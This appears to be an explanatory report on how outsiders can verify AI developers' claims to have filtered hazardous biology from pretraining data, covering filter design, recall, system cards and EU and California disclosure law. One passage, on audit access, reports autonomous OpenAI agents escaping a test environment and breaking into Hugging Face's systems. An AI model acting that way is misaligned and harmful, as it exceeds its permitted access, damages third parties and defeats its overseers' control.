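# Verifying developers' claims about what was filtered from pretraining data

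## What a filtering claim says and why outsiders cannot check it directly

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns most of its facts from a pretraining corpus, the large body of text and other data on which its developer first trains it. Some of that text could help a person cause severe harm. Papers on how viruses spread between mammals are an example, though most of them are legal to publish and useful to ordinary medicine. Some developers try to remove such hazardous content before training starts. The advantage of filtering is that its effects last longer than those of safeguards added after training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that users can get around those later safeguards by prompting the model cleverly or training it further, because the model still has the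 knowledge.

A filtering claim is a developer's statement that it removed some kind of content from its training data. Such statements tend to lack detail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the leading developers that had mentioned this kind of filtering gave precise details of it. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust, partly because of how developers prepare their data.

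### From raw web pages to training data

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one recent pipeline step by step. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. The company started with 245 billion raw web pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It extracted the text and deleted exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. It then sorted these into mathematics, code, science, English and non-English text and removed near-copies within each group.

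Not counting the non-English part, that second round of deduplication cut about 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one unit). Simple rules based on features such as document length then cut the total to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers, small models that score each document, cut it to 9.7 trillion. Source code and scanned PDFs went through separate pipelines.

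Nearly all of that filtering was about quality. A filter for hazardous content is one more pass over the same documents, and O'Brien and colleagues published a complete one for biology. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on weapons-relevant biology, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms without further checks, which covered about 92% of the pretraining corpus. In the fuller version of the filter, a classifier scored each passage in the remaining documents for how likely it was to be hazardous. If any passage scored above 0.0105, the filter removed the whole document.

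That cut-off is called the threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that also scored documents and removed those above a threshold, which was 0.939. The lower of the two thresholds is not necessarily stricter, because they belong to different classifiers with different scales. Someone without the classifier therefore cannot interpret its threshold.

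Developers handle the loss of filtered data in different ways. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. For one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of science about the same. Rathi and Radford filter tokens instead, leaving the document in place and either stopping the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens or replacing those tokens with a blank marker. They reason that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents discards a lot of good text.

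A developer that filters only its web crawl misses the data added after pretraining. The next stage, midtraining or annealing, is shorter and uses selected material. Beam's first midtraining stage used 850 billion tokens, 90% of them new, and Reflection used other companies' open models to rewrite source material into tutorials, problems and worked solutions. Another 100 billion tokens followed, and then post-training, which teaches the model how to behave and carry out tasks. Data for these later stages can contain a higher share of scientific material than the web does. About 30% of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data came from academic sources, and their keyword list flagged 9.4% of the annealing documents, compared with 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

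### Recall, false positives and residual

A hypothetical corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. A filter flags 10,000 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, is 90%. The other 9,100 flagged documents are false positives, harmless text that the developer loses. The residual, the hazardous content still in the data after filtering, is 100 documents.

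Now the developer lowers the threshold, and the filter flags 50,000 documents, including 980 of the hazardous ones. Recall rises to 98% and the residual falls to 20, but false positives rise to 49,020, many of them presumably good biology. The choice of threshold depends on how much useful science a developer will give up to remove each additional hazardous document, so no single setting is correct.

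A filter with high recall can also leave many hazardous documents in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of about 98% for their keyword list, and their pretraining corpus held about 410 million documents. If one document in a thousand were hazardous (again an invented figure), 98% recall would leave about 8,200 of them in. The model may also be trained on each one more than once, since developers repeat the text they value most. Beam went through its science data 2.1 times on average.

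Nobody knows a filter's recall on a full corpus, because measuring it would take a list of every hazardous document in the corpus, and a developer with that list could remove the documents directly. Developers instead estimate recall on a small set of labelled documents, so even an honestly reported figure can be wrong if the corpus differs from that set. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write some. The classifier that did best on this synthetic set was a large model with written instructions on what counts as harmful. When they added it as a second filtering step on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly *better* on questions about weapons than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

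### The five parts of a filtering claim

"We filtered hazardous biology from the training data" sounds like one statement. It contains, or at least invites the reader to assume, five:

1. The developer ran a filter for this kind of content.
2. The filter covered all the training data, at every stage.
3. The filter caught most of the hazardous content.
4. The released weights came from the filtered data.
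5. The model therefore lacks the hazardous knowledge.

Part 1 depends on what the filter was for. Reflection AI states in its introduction that it filtered "harmful content" from Beam's pretraining data. Its safety chapter shows that this meant personal data and material unsuitable for the workplace, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. A reader who stopped at the introduction could easily believe that the company had removed weapons-relevant biology.

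Part 2 can fail because of the later stages, or because the developer adds data during pretraining. Reflection built its system so that it can add valuable new data to a pretraining run already under way. This is sensible engineering, but a filter that covered all the data on the first day may not have covered all of it by the last.

Part 4 matters because developers train more than one model, and a file of weights has no label showing which data the model was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained several models with the same architecture, including an unfiltered comparison model, which was trained in the same way on the same data but without the filter.

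The first four parts are about what the developer did, while part 5 is a conclusion about the model that may not follow even when the other four are true. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, knew some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents. It seems to have learned this from stray French phrases in those documents. Part 5 is also the only part that an outsider can test by questioning the model. A good result does not establish the other four, since a model can seem ignorant because its developer trained it to refuse, or because it is too weak to know much about anything. Nor can an outsider tell from a bad result which of the earlier parts went wrong.

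### Who can see what

| Who | What they normally see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| User with API access | The model's answers | Part 5, roughly |
| Researcher with open weights | The answers, the weights and the model's internal workings | Part 5, more thoroughly |
| Auditor under contract | Whatever the contract allows | Parts 1 to 4 only if it includes data, code and logs |
| Regulator | Whatever the law makes the developer hand over | The developer's account of parts 1 to 4, and more if the law gives access to data |
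| Developer | Everything | Parts 1, 2 and 4 directly, parts 3 and 5 by estimate |

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) lists what each kind of release discloses. An API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, discloses only the model's answers. Open weights also disclose the model's parameters and design, but not its training data or training procedure. Only a fully open release includes those, so a model that people call "open" may be no easier to check for filtering than a closed one.

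*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) contrasts access to the model itself, which ranges from "black-box" (answers only) to "white-box" (weights and internal activity), with "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and logs. Checking parts 1 to 4 of a filtering claim requires outside-the-box access. According to the same paper, evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data or even basic documentation of training, and developers decide what they do receive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive, and that they get days rather than weeks to work.

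*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the response after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation was not about training data, but if outsiders got only this much access after a serious breach, they are unlikely to get much for checking a claim about data filtering.

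Regulators could in principle demand more. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that they would often need to, because checking a developer's statements about personal information may require the dataset itself, and checking statements about data processing may require the source code. They also warn that government agencies have few AI experts who could use such access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose publicly, lists training data among the subjects on which they are most opaque.

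### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A novelist who believes that a company trained its model on her book would find even this hard to prove from outside. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that she would have to show that her test rarely gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on the book. She cannot show this, because she does not know what else was in the training data and cannot afford to retrain a large model without her book. She might instead get the model to reproduce long stretches of her text, or detect in it a unique marker that she planted in the book before publication. Either would be enough, because her claim is about a single document.

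A claim that certain content is absent from a corpus covers every document in it, so one counterexample refutes the claim, but no number of clean test results can prove it. A model's failure to recite a hazardous paper is weak evidence that the paper was filtered out because, as Shen and colleagues note, a model can memorize a text without ever reproducing it. An inspector who reads the dataset and finds it clean must still determine whether the model was trained on other data. Shen and colleagues judge it very difficult to verify that a developer has disclosed all of its training data unless the checker already knows which documents to test for.

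Filtering claims are also hard to check because hazardous content is a category rather than a list of titles. A search for the exact words of a known paper will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a lecture on the same method. Two competent biologists may disagree about which papers belong in the category.

The developer holds everything that would help with these problems: the raw crawl, the filter's code, the labelled examples, the discarded documents, and the records that connect data to weights. Those records can be very good. Reflection AI froze Beam's pretraining data in exact training order before the first training step, made every stretch of text traceable to its source document, and ran a separate check on all of it. An inspector with that archive could verify much of parts 1 and 2 for the pretraining stage, but Reflection owns the archive and ran the check itself.

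Secrecy about data is not a sign that a filtering claim is false. In a plain-language account of its filtering study, *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI says companies keep their pretraining private because of competition and the risk of copyright suits. Both reasons apply equally to a company that filtered carefully. Liu and Sharma conclude that the trainer should bear the burden of proof, partly because checking the work independently would require repeating a very expensive training run.

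People disagree about how a developer should meet that burden. Some want developers to publish what they filtered and how, with legal penalties for false statements. Others would have developers report the details confidentially to a regulator, since much of what a checker needs is commercially sensitive or unsafe to publish. Others want auditors to examine the data, the filter and the logs directly. Some would test the model instead of examining the data, because they think the danger comes from the information the model has retained. And some cryptographers favor mathematical proof. The developer would publish a short value that fixes its dataset without revealing it, then prove that particular documents are not in that dataset and that the released weights were trained on it.

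## What developers' published documents say about filtering

Developers usually make filtering claims in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its training, tests and safeguards. Cards can be very long, but the part about training data is often short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its section on training data has one sentence about filtering. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has one. Neither sentence mentions weapons or biology.

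OpenAI was more specific a year earlier, about two models whose weights it gave away.

### The gpt-oss claim

In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". According to the card, OpenAI did this by reusing the "CBRN pre-training filters" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) from GPT-4o, an earlier model.

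The card also explains why open weights need different protection. Once anyone can download a model, OpenAI can't add safeguards or withdraw it, and a determined attacker can train away its refusals more easily than they can undo the effects of data filtering.

This statement is a real filtering claim because OpenAI names a hazard, identifies a filter and ties both to particular models. An outsider still can't verify much from it, because the filter's name doesn't show how it works, what threshold OpenAI chose or how many documents it removed. The word "especially" implies that the filter also covered other harmful content, but doesn't indicate which kinds.

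OpenAI built the filter for GPT-4o, released more than a year before gpt-oss, and reused it for gpt-oss, whose training data focused on science, mathematics and coding. Hazardous and harmless biology are hardest to tell apart in scientific text. If the gpt-oss data contained more scientific text than the GPT-4o data, any error rates that OpenAI had measured for GPT-4o may no longer have applied.

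The claim also covers only pretraining. OpenAI then post-trained the models on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. Its description of that stage does not mention the filter, so readers cannot tell whether those problems included hazardous material.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, says that the company also downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. The card's pretraining section doesn't mention this. Downsampling means using less of a dataset, either by dropping some of its documents or by repeating them less often. If 100 hazardous documents had slipped past the filter into one of these datasets, dropping half of the dataset's documents at random would leave about 50 of them. Halving the number of repeats would leave all 100, but the model would see each one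 less often. Either method would also reduce the harmless biology in the dataset by the same proportion.

If tests showed that gpt-oss was weak at some part of biology, the cause could be the filter, the downsampling or both, but a reader who had seen only the model card would attribute the weakness to the filter.

The published scores do not show how well the filter worked either. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, a widely used closed model at the time, on HealthBench, a test built from realistic medical conversations. One would expect that result from a precise filter that removed dangerous methods and left medicine alone, but also from a filter that removed almost nothing. In its main safety tests, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model to a dangerous level, and whether the release would go much beyond what other open models could already do. It answered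 no to both. Those questions are sensible for deciding on a release, but OpenAI would have needed an unfiltered comparison model to isolate the filter's effect.

### How OpenAI's wording has changed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss but kept its weights private. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". It says it used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool that detects harmful text, "to help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content". The only example it gives of such content is explicit material, such as sexual content involving a minor.

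In the gpt-oss card, "harmful or sensitive content" may include weapons-relevant biology, but OpenAI's statement would be true even if the classifiers looked only for sexual material. The word "rigorous" also has no agreed, measurable meaning.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI no longer mentioned the Moderation API and now said that its classifiers helped to "prevent or reduce" the use of such content. This wording is arguably more honest, since no filter catches everything, but it is also a weaker commitment, because a developer could meet it by removing a single harmful document.

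The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 is shorter still. In its section on data, OpenAI states that the data was "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information". The card no longer mentions safety classifiers or harmful content. OpenAI may well have used the classifiers anyway, since the sentence begins by likening Astra to the company's other models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the filtering changed or only the wording.

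Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improved alignment (roughly, how well its behavior matches what its developer intends) to the composition of its pretraining data. So the company did choose data with safety in mind, though a different kind of safety. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter out research papers describing how an AI system might deceive people or sabotage their work. A developer could therefore truthfully use a phrase like "filtered for safety" after removing any one of these categories: personal data, abuse material, weapons information or descriptions of misbehaving AI.

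The Astra card's public change log records that OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results on September 22 because it had misconfigured the original tests. OpenAI could correct those scores because they were specific enough to be wrong, whereas the sentence about its data processing pipeline is probably too vague to ever require a correction.

### Anthropic's cards

In the Fable 5.1 card, also from September 2026, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The card has four sentences on Anthropic's web crawler, which follows website owners' instructions and does not access pages that require a password.

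Classification means sorting documents by some property, and the sentence does not specify which. Reflection AI used it to separate mathematics from code and to score quality. Anthropic could mean the classifier for weapons-related text that its own researchers built in 2025, but the sentence would be equally true of a developer that had never considered filtering such text.

Judging by the rest of the card, these models probably have hazardous knowledge. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has the same weights but different safeguards, which block high-risk requests and which Anthropic relaxes for life scientists it has vetted. Whatever Anthropic removed from the data, it relies on access controls to keep this ability from the wrong people. This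 section is best read as making no filtering claim about weapons, and a developer that wants to serve biologists has an obvious reason not to make one.

A developer could also train a filtered model for the public, then continue training a second copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered scientists. The two models would have different weights, and a filtering claim about the public model would substantially support a safety argument.

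Anthropic has since published a card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) covers the card's training section in one line of a long review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and finds no meaningful differences from earlier versions.

Anthropic appears to have been more definite about another hazard, cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5. But a task usually means an exercise that a model practices on, such as finding a flaw in a program. Leaving out these exercises is different from removing text about cybersecurity, so the model may still have read thousands of web pages on how people break into computers.

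### The statements side by side

The table compares the passages on training data in three release documents with O'Brien and colleagues' description of their own filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The numbers in brackets refer to the five parts of a filtering claim: (1) the developer ran the filter, (2) the filter covered all the data, (3) it caught most of the hazardous content, (4) the released weights came from the filtered data, and (5) the model lacks the knowledge.

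| | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard named (1) | Biosecurity, within a CBRN filter | None | None | Weapons-relevant biology |
| Method (1) | GPT-4o's filters, not described | "Data processing pipeline" | "Classification" | Keyword list, then a classifier |
| Stages covered (2) | Pretraining | Not stated | "In the course of training" | Pretraining and annealing |
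| Amount removed (3) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Keyword list flagged 8.4% of pretraining documents; the classifier then cleared some |
| Recall (3) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 98% for the keyword list |
| Link to released weights (4) | Developer's word | Developer's word | Developer's word | Researchers' word |
| Unfiltered comparison model (5) | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes |

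The amount removed is only loosely related to part 3. A filter that discards 5% of a corpus may be thorough, or it may remove a lot of ordinary biology while missing the worst documents. Still, any developer that ran a filter can easily count what it deleted, and the figure would at least rule out a filter that did nothing.

No developer in the table offers evidence beyond its own statement that the released weights came from the filtered data. Successive releases also make it harder to tell which model a statement describes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, applies a single description of the training data to Astra and all subsequent releases in the model's lifecycle.

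These gaps are consistent with the low scores for openness about training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A higher score would mean that developers had disclosed more information, which outsiders would still have to check.

### What researchers report

Developers know how to describe a filter properly, because their own researchers do it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of finding CBRN content. The one that took the least compute was to search for names from a list. Another used a simple statistical classifier on pairs of neighboring words. For a third, the researchers trained a "canary" model on hazardous text and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. They also tried a small language model trained on labelled examples and a large one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions.

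They published an F1 score for all but the list of names. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The team scanned the whole corpus with the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over it would have cost too much. They also read samples of the flagged content and judged that it was what they meant to remove.

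That is far more than any of the cards contain, but a reader still has to treat an F1 score with care, because it depends on the share of hazardous documents in the test set. The hypothetical filter from the previous section caught 900 of 1,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of a million, and wrongly flagged 9,100 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its recall was 90%, its precision was 9%, and its F1 was 0.16. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter with the same error rates would again catch 900 hazardous documents but wrongly flag only about nine harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.94.

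The same filter scored higher on the second test because hazardous documents made up half of the test set but only a thousandth of the corpus. A card that reported "F1 of 0.94" would sound precise but omit what a reader most needs to know, how the developer built the test set. Unlike F1, recall does not change when a developer adds more harmless documents to the test.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in pairs, one with the filter and one without, and published curves showing how much hazardous and harmless knowledge the filtered models kept at different thresholds. A developer could publish the same curves for a product. But the Anthropic study describes an experiment, and the fact that Anthropic also trains Claude is not enough to make the results evidence about a released Claude model.

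Someone who has built such a filter would also want to learn from a system card whether the developer used a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages. They would want to know whether the developer replaced deleted documents with harmless ones on neighboring subjects, since that can determine how much ordinary biology the model loses. If the model did lose some, they would want to know whether the developer tried to restore it with extra training on safe material. They would look for a comparison with an unfiltered model, showing how much the filtered model lost in dangerous abilities and how much in related useful knowledge. They would also ask whether the tests consisted of textbook questions or longer practical tasks designed by experts, and whether the developer ran these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones.

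These questions apply equally to sceptical claims about filtering. Staff at AI companies sometimes say that filtering removes too much useful knowledge or achieves too little. Without details of what the company tried, an outsider can't tell whether it tested a careful filter properly or gave up after trying a crude one.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

The gpt-oss statement is the best candidate for rewriting, since it already names a hazard. A testable version might read as follows, with every figure invented:

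> We ran our biology filter on all the data for gpt-oss-120b, in pretraining and every later stage. The appendix defines what the filter targets. The filter removed 0.8% of pretraining documents and 1.1% of documents from later stages. Three biologists picked 500 hazardous documents from the raw corpus, and the filter caught 465 of them. We trained the released weights only on the filtered data. The released model answers 38% of our virology questions correctly, compared with 61% for the same model trained without the filter.

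Anyone with the questions could check the 38% within a day, because the weights are public. They couldn't check the 61% without the comparison model. An auditor with the raw data could run the filter again and count the deletions. The 93% recall would need more thought, because it depends on how the biologists found their 500 documents. If they searched for technical terms, they would mostly have found documents that a keyword filter also finds, and the true recall could be a good deal lower. A careful version of the claim would explain how they searched.

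Training a comparison model without the filter is the expensive part of testing the filter's effect. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so training it again without the filter would roughly double that total. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer hours. OpenAI could have trained an unfiltered version of that model instead, although a filter's effect on a small model may not carry over exactly to a larger one.

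Most of the other sentences would take little work to write, because the developer must already have the information to run the filter. Some details, most likely the definition in the appendix, could help someone find the removed material or get around the filter. The share of documents removed and the list of training stages carry much less risk, but none of the three cards in the table gives the share, and the cards for the two newest models don't clearly list the stages.

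## The case for public disclosure backed by legal penalties

A developer that leaves these details out of its system card usually faces no consequences. One remedy is a law that requires every developer to publish a short statement about its training data in a standard format, and penalizes those that publish nothing or something false.

Such a statement takes little work to produce, and if every company uses the same form, readers can compare them line by line, which is nearly impossible with system cards. A short summary can also leave out the filter's code, its thresholds and the documents, so a company reveals few trade secrets.

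The penalty gives readers a reason to believe the statement. Suppose a proper filter for hazardous biology would cost a developer €10 million, and the fine for lying about having one is €600 million. Lying then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 10/600, or about 1.7%. If the fine were €10,000, lying would pay even if discovery were certain. These figures are invented and ignore the damage to the company's reputation, but they show why the size of the penalty matters. Even a large fine deters nobody when the chance of detection is close to zero, and that chance is zero if the statement is too vague to be false.

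The European Union and California have both passed laws of roughly this kind. The EU's law is more detailed, and EU regulators recently began enforcing it.

### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if the provider gives the model away. "General-purpose AI model" is the legal term for models such as GPT and Claude that can do many kinds of task. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

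The completed form, the Public Summary, has three sections. In Section 1 the provider identifies the model and ticks a size range for each type of data. For text the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so two datasets in the middle range can differ in size by a factor of up to ten thousand. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the use of ranges.

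In Section 2, the provider names the large public datasets it used and describes its licensed, private, user and synthetic data in more general terms. It also lists the web domains that supplied the most content, which for a large company means the top 10% of domains by volume. Section 3 covers how the provider processed the data, with one part on copyright holders who opted out of training, one on illegal content, and an optional part for anything else.

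The template improves on the system cards in one way, by requiring a Public Summary to cover the data from every stage of training. A company therefore can't describe its web crawl and leave out data it added later. But the form has no field for the stages at which a particular filter ran.

The template's purpose explains much of what is missing. Under recital 107 of the Act, an official explanation of the article, the summary should help people, particularly copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. The summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". A novelist who suspects that a company trained on her books wants to know which websites it crawled, but doesn't need to know the recall of its biology filter.

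### What Section 3.2 covers

In Section 3.2, the part of the form closest to a filtering claim, the provider gives a "general description" of what it did to exclude or remove content that is illegal under EU law from its training data. The template's examples are blacklists, keywords and classifiers, much the same tools that O'Brien and colleagues used for biology. The provider does not have to reveal trade secrets or details of its internal practices.

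The Commission calls such measures "advisable" where the data is likely to contain illegal material. A provider that took none can apparently say so and still have filled in the form correctly. Section 3.2 also excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. Most hazardous biology isn't illegal, so it hardly matters whether this exclusion applies to a filter for it. That is unclear, because such a filter is meant to make a model less capable.

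The template lists child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorized use of protected works as kinds of illegal content. Of these, only terrorist content is likely to include instructions for a biological weapon. The template doesn't define the term, but it is defined in Regulation (EU) 2021/784, which lets authorities order websites to remove terrorist content within an hour. The definition covers material that incites, solicits or threatens terrorist offences, or that recruits for a terrorist group. It also covers instruction in making or using weapons or dangerous substances *for the purpose of* committing such an offence. The regulation exempts material that people disseminate for education, journalism, art or research, if an assessment establishes that this is the true purpose.

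Whether a text is terrorist content therefore depends largely on its purpose, whereas its danger depends on what a reader can learn from it. The two can come apart, as these invented examples show:

| Document | Terrorist content? | Useful for making a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group's guide to making a toxin for an attack | Yes | Yes, if the method works |
| A post that praises an attack and calls for more | Yes | No |
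| A journal article on how a virus came to spread between mammals | No | Possibly |
| A university's protocol for growing a dangerous bacterium | No | Possibly |
| A post that copies the protocol and urges readers to use it in an attack | Yes | As much as the protocol |

A model could learn the same laboratory steps from the university's protocol as from the post that copies it, but Section 3.2 would cover only the post.

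Developers who filter for hazardous biology mostly target lawful documents like the article and the protocol. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, took their list of filter terms from scientific papers. A provider that ran their filter would have no duty to mention it in Section 3.2. Another provider could truthfully write there that it uses classifiers to remove terrorist content, while leaving every virology paper in the data. A hurried reader could mistake that for a claim to have filtered out material about weapons.

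Providers might also disclose a biology filter in two other places on the form. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part, so a developer that removed hazardous documents from Common Crawl arguably has to explain briefly why. This rule doesn't cover pages that the company's own crawler collected. A provider could also describe its filter in the optional Section 3.3. Under the notice, providers are to report everything in the summary accurately and in good faith, so a claim there would presumably carry more legal weight than the same claim in a system card.

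### Dates, fines and checks

The duty to publish began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026. It can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

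Fines of that size could deter almost anyone, so the main weakness is in detecting violations. Under paragraph 26 of the notice, the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not review the data work by work or check whether the provider used specific content. If a provider writes that it removed terrorist manuals with a keyword list, the AI Office could object that the description lacks detail, but it would not search the data for manuals the list missed as part of this supervision.

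This limit makes sense for copyright because the owner of a book can sue, but hazardous biology data has no owner with a similar reason to do so.

A false description would still breach the duty to report accurately, and the AI Office has wider powers of investigation that could expose it. But officials would need a reason to investigate, which may come from someone inside the company. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. An engineer who knows that a filter never ran is more likely to expose a false description than an official reading the form.

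### What companies have published

For most of the first year, the largest developers seem to have ignored the duty. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a search, lasting until January 2026, that started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no Public Summaries from any of them. A month earlier, Open Future had made a similar complaint about three major providers in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. All three had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that companies can use to show they comply with the Act.

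Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries from smaller developers and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not mention the law. They assessed all five against 242 questions. One evaluator gave each answer zero, half a point or a full point and weighted it by importance, and a second person checked the result. The transparency grade combined scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade combined scores for accessibility and ease of comprehension.

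Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss national initiative, scored highest, at 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, at 33.3% and 24.5%. Where the form asks about data from public sources, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Apertus's score shows that a small team can fill in the form well. The score is weak evidence about filtering, since only 17 of the 242 metrics concern Section 3, and some of those are about copyright. The evaluators also read the documents, not the training data, so they could not tell whether a filter had run, let alone whether it had worked.

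More developers published summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked version 1 and dated July 30, three days before the AI Office could act. The law requires the summary at release, and OpenAI had released the model the previous December. A few days later, the research group behind the January search had collected 39 summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80. The most likely explanation is the threat of fines, since the duty itself had not changed. This is the best evidence so far that penalties work, at least for getting companies to publish something.

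Much of what they published lacks detail. On the running list, GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. Gemini 3 Pro does slightly better, with a C+ and a C. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain measure to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did. xAI's summary for its Grok model named no relevant measures in the section on illegal content.

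The list also includes 46 models that, according to the lab's preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't appear to have one. One is gpt-oss, for which OpenAI said it had filtered out hazardous biology. OpenAI released it on August 5, 2025, three days after the duty began.

A general answer is apparently enough for a high mark on Section 3, which covers data processing, so a high mark there is little evidence of what a company removed. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives 25 of 64 summaries 100% for transparency on this section. These include the summaries for DeepSeek-V4 and Midjourney's image and video models, whose overall transparency grades are D+ and D. GPT-6 Astra scores 90% on this section but 46% on public datasets, where companies are asked for names and links.

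The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. It asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had also contacted developers that had not published the training-data form. Companies that fail to answer can receive a second request and then a fine. Developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety and security. On training data, the EU's first enforcement step focused on copyright and missing forms, which is consistent with the form's purpose.

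### California's two laws

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of required information, including how the developer cleaned or filtered the data. The law also requires developers to say why they did this. This requirement goes further than Section 3.2 of the EU template because it isn't limited to illegal content. A developer that removed lawful virology papers would seem to have to disclose that it had modified the data, and why.

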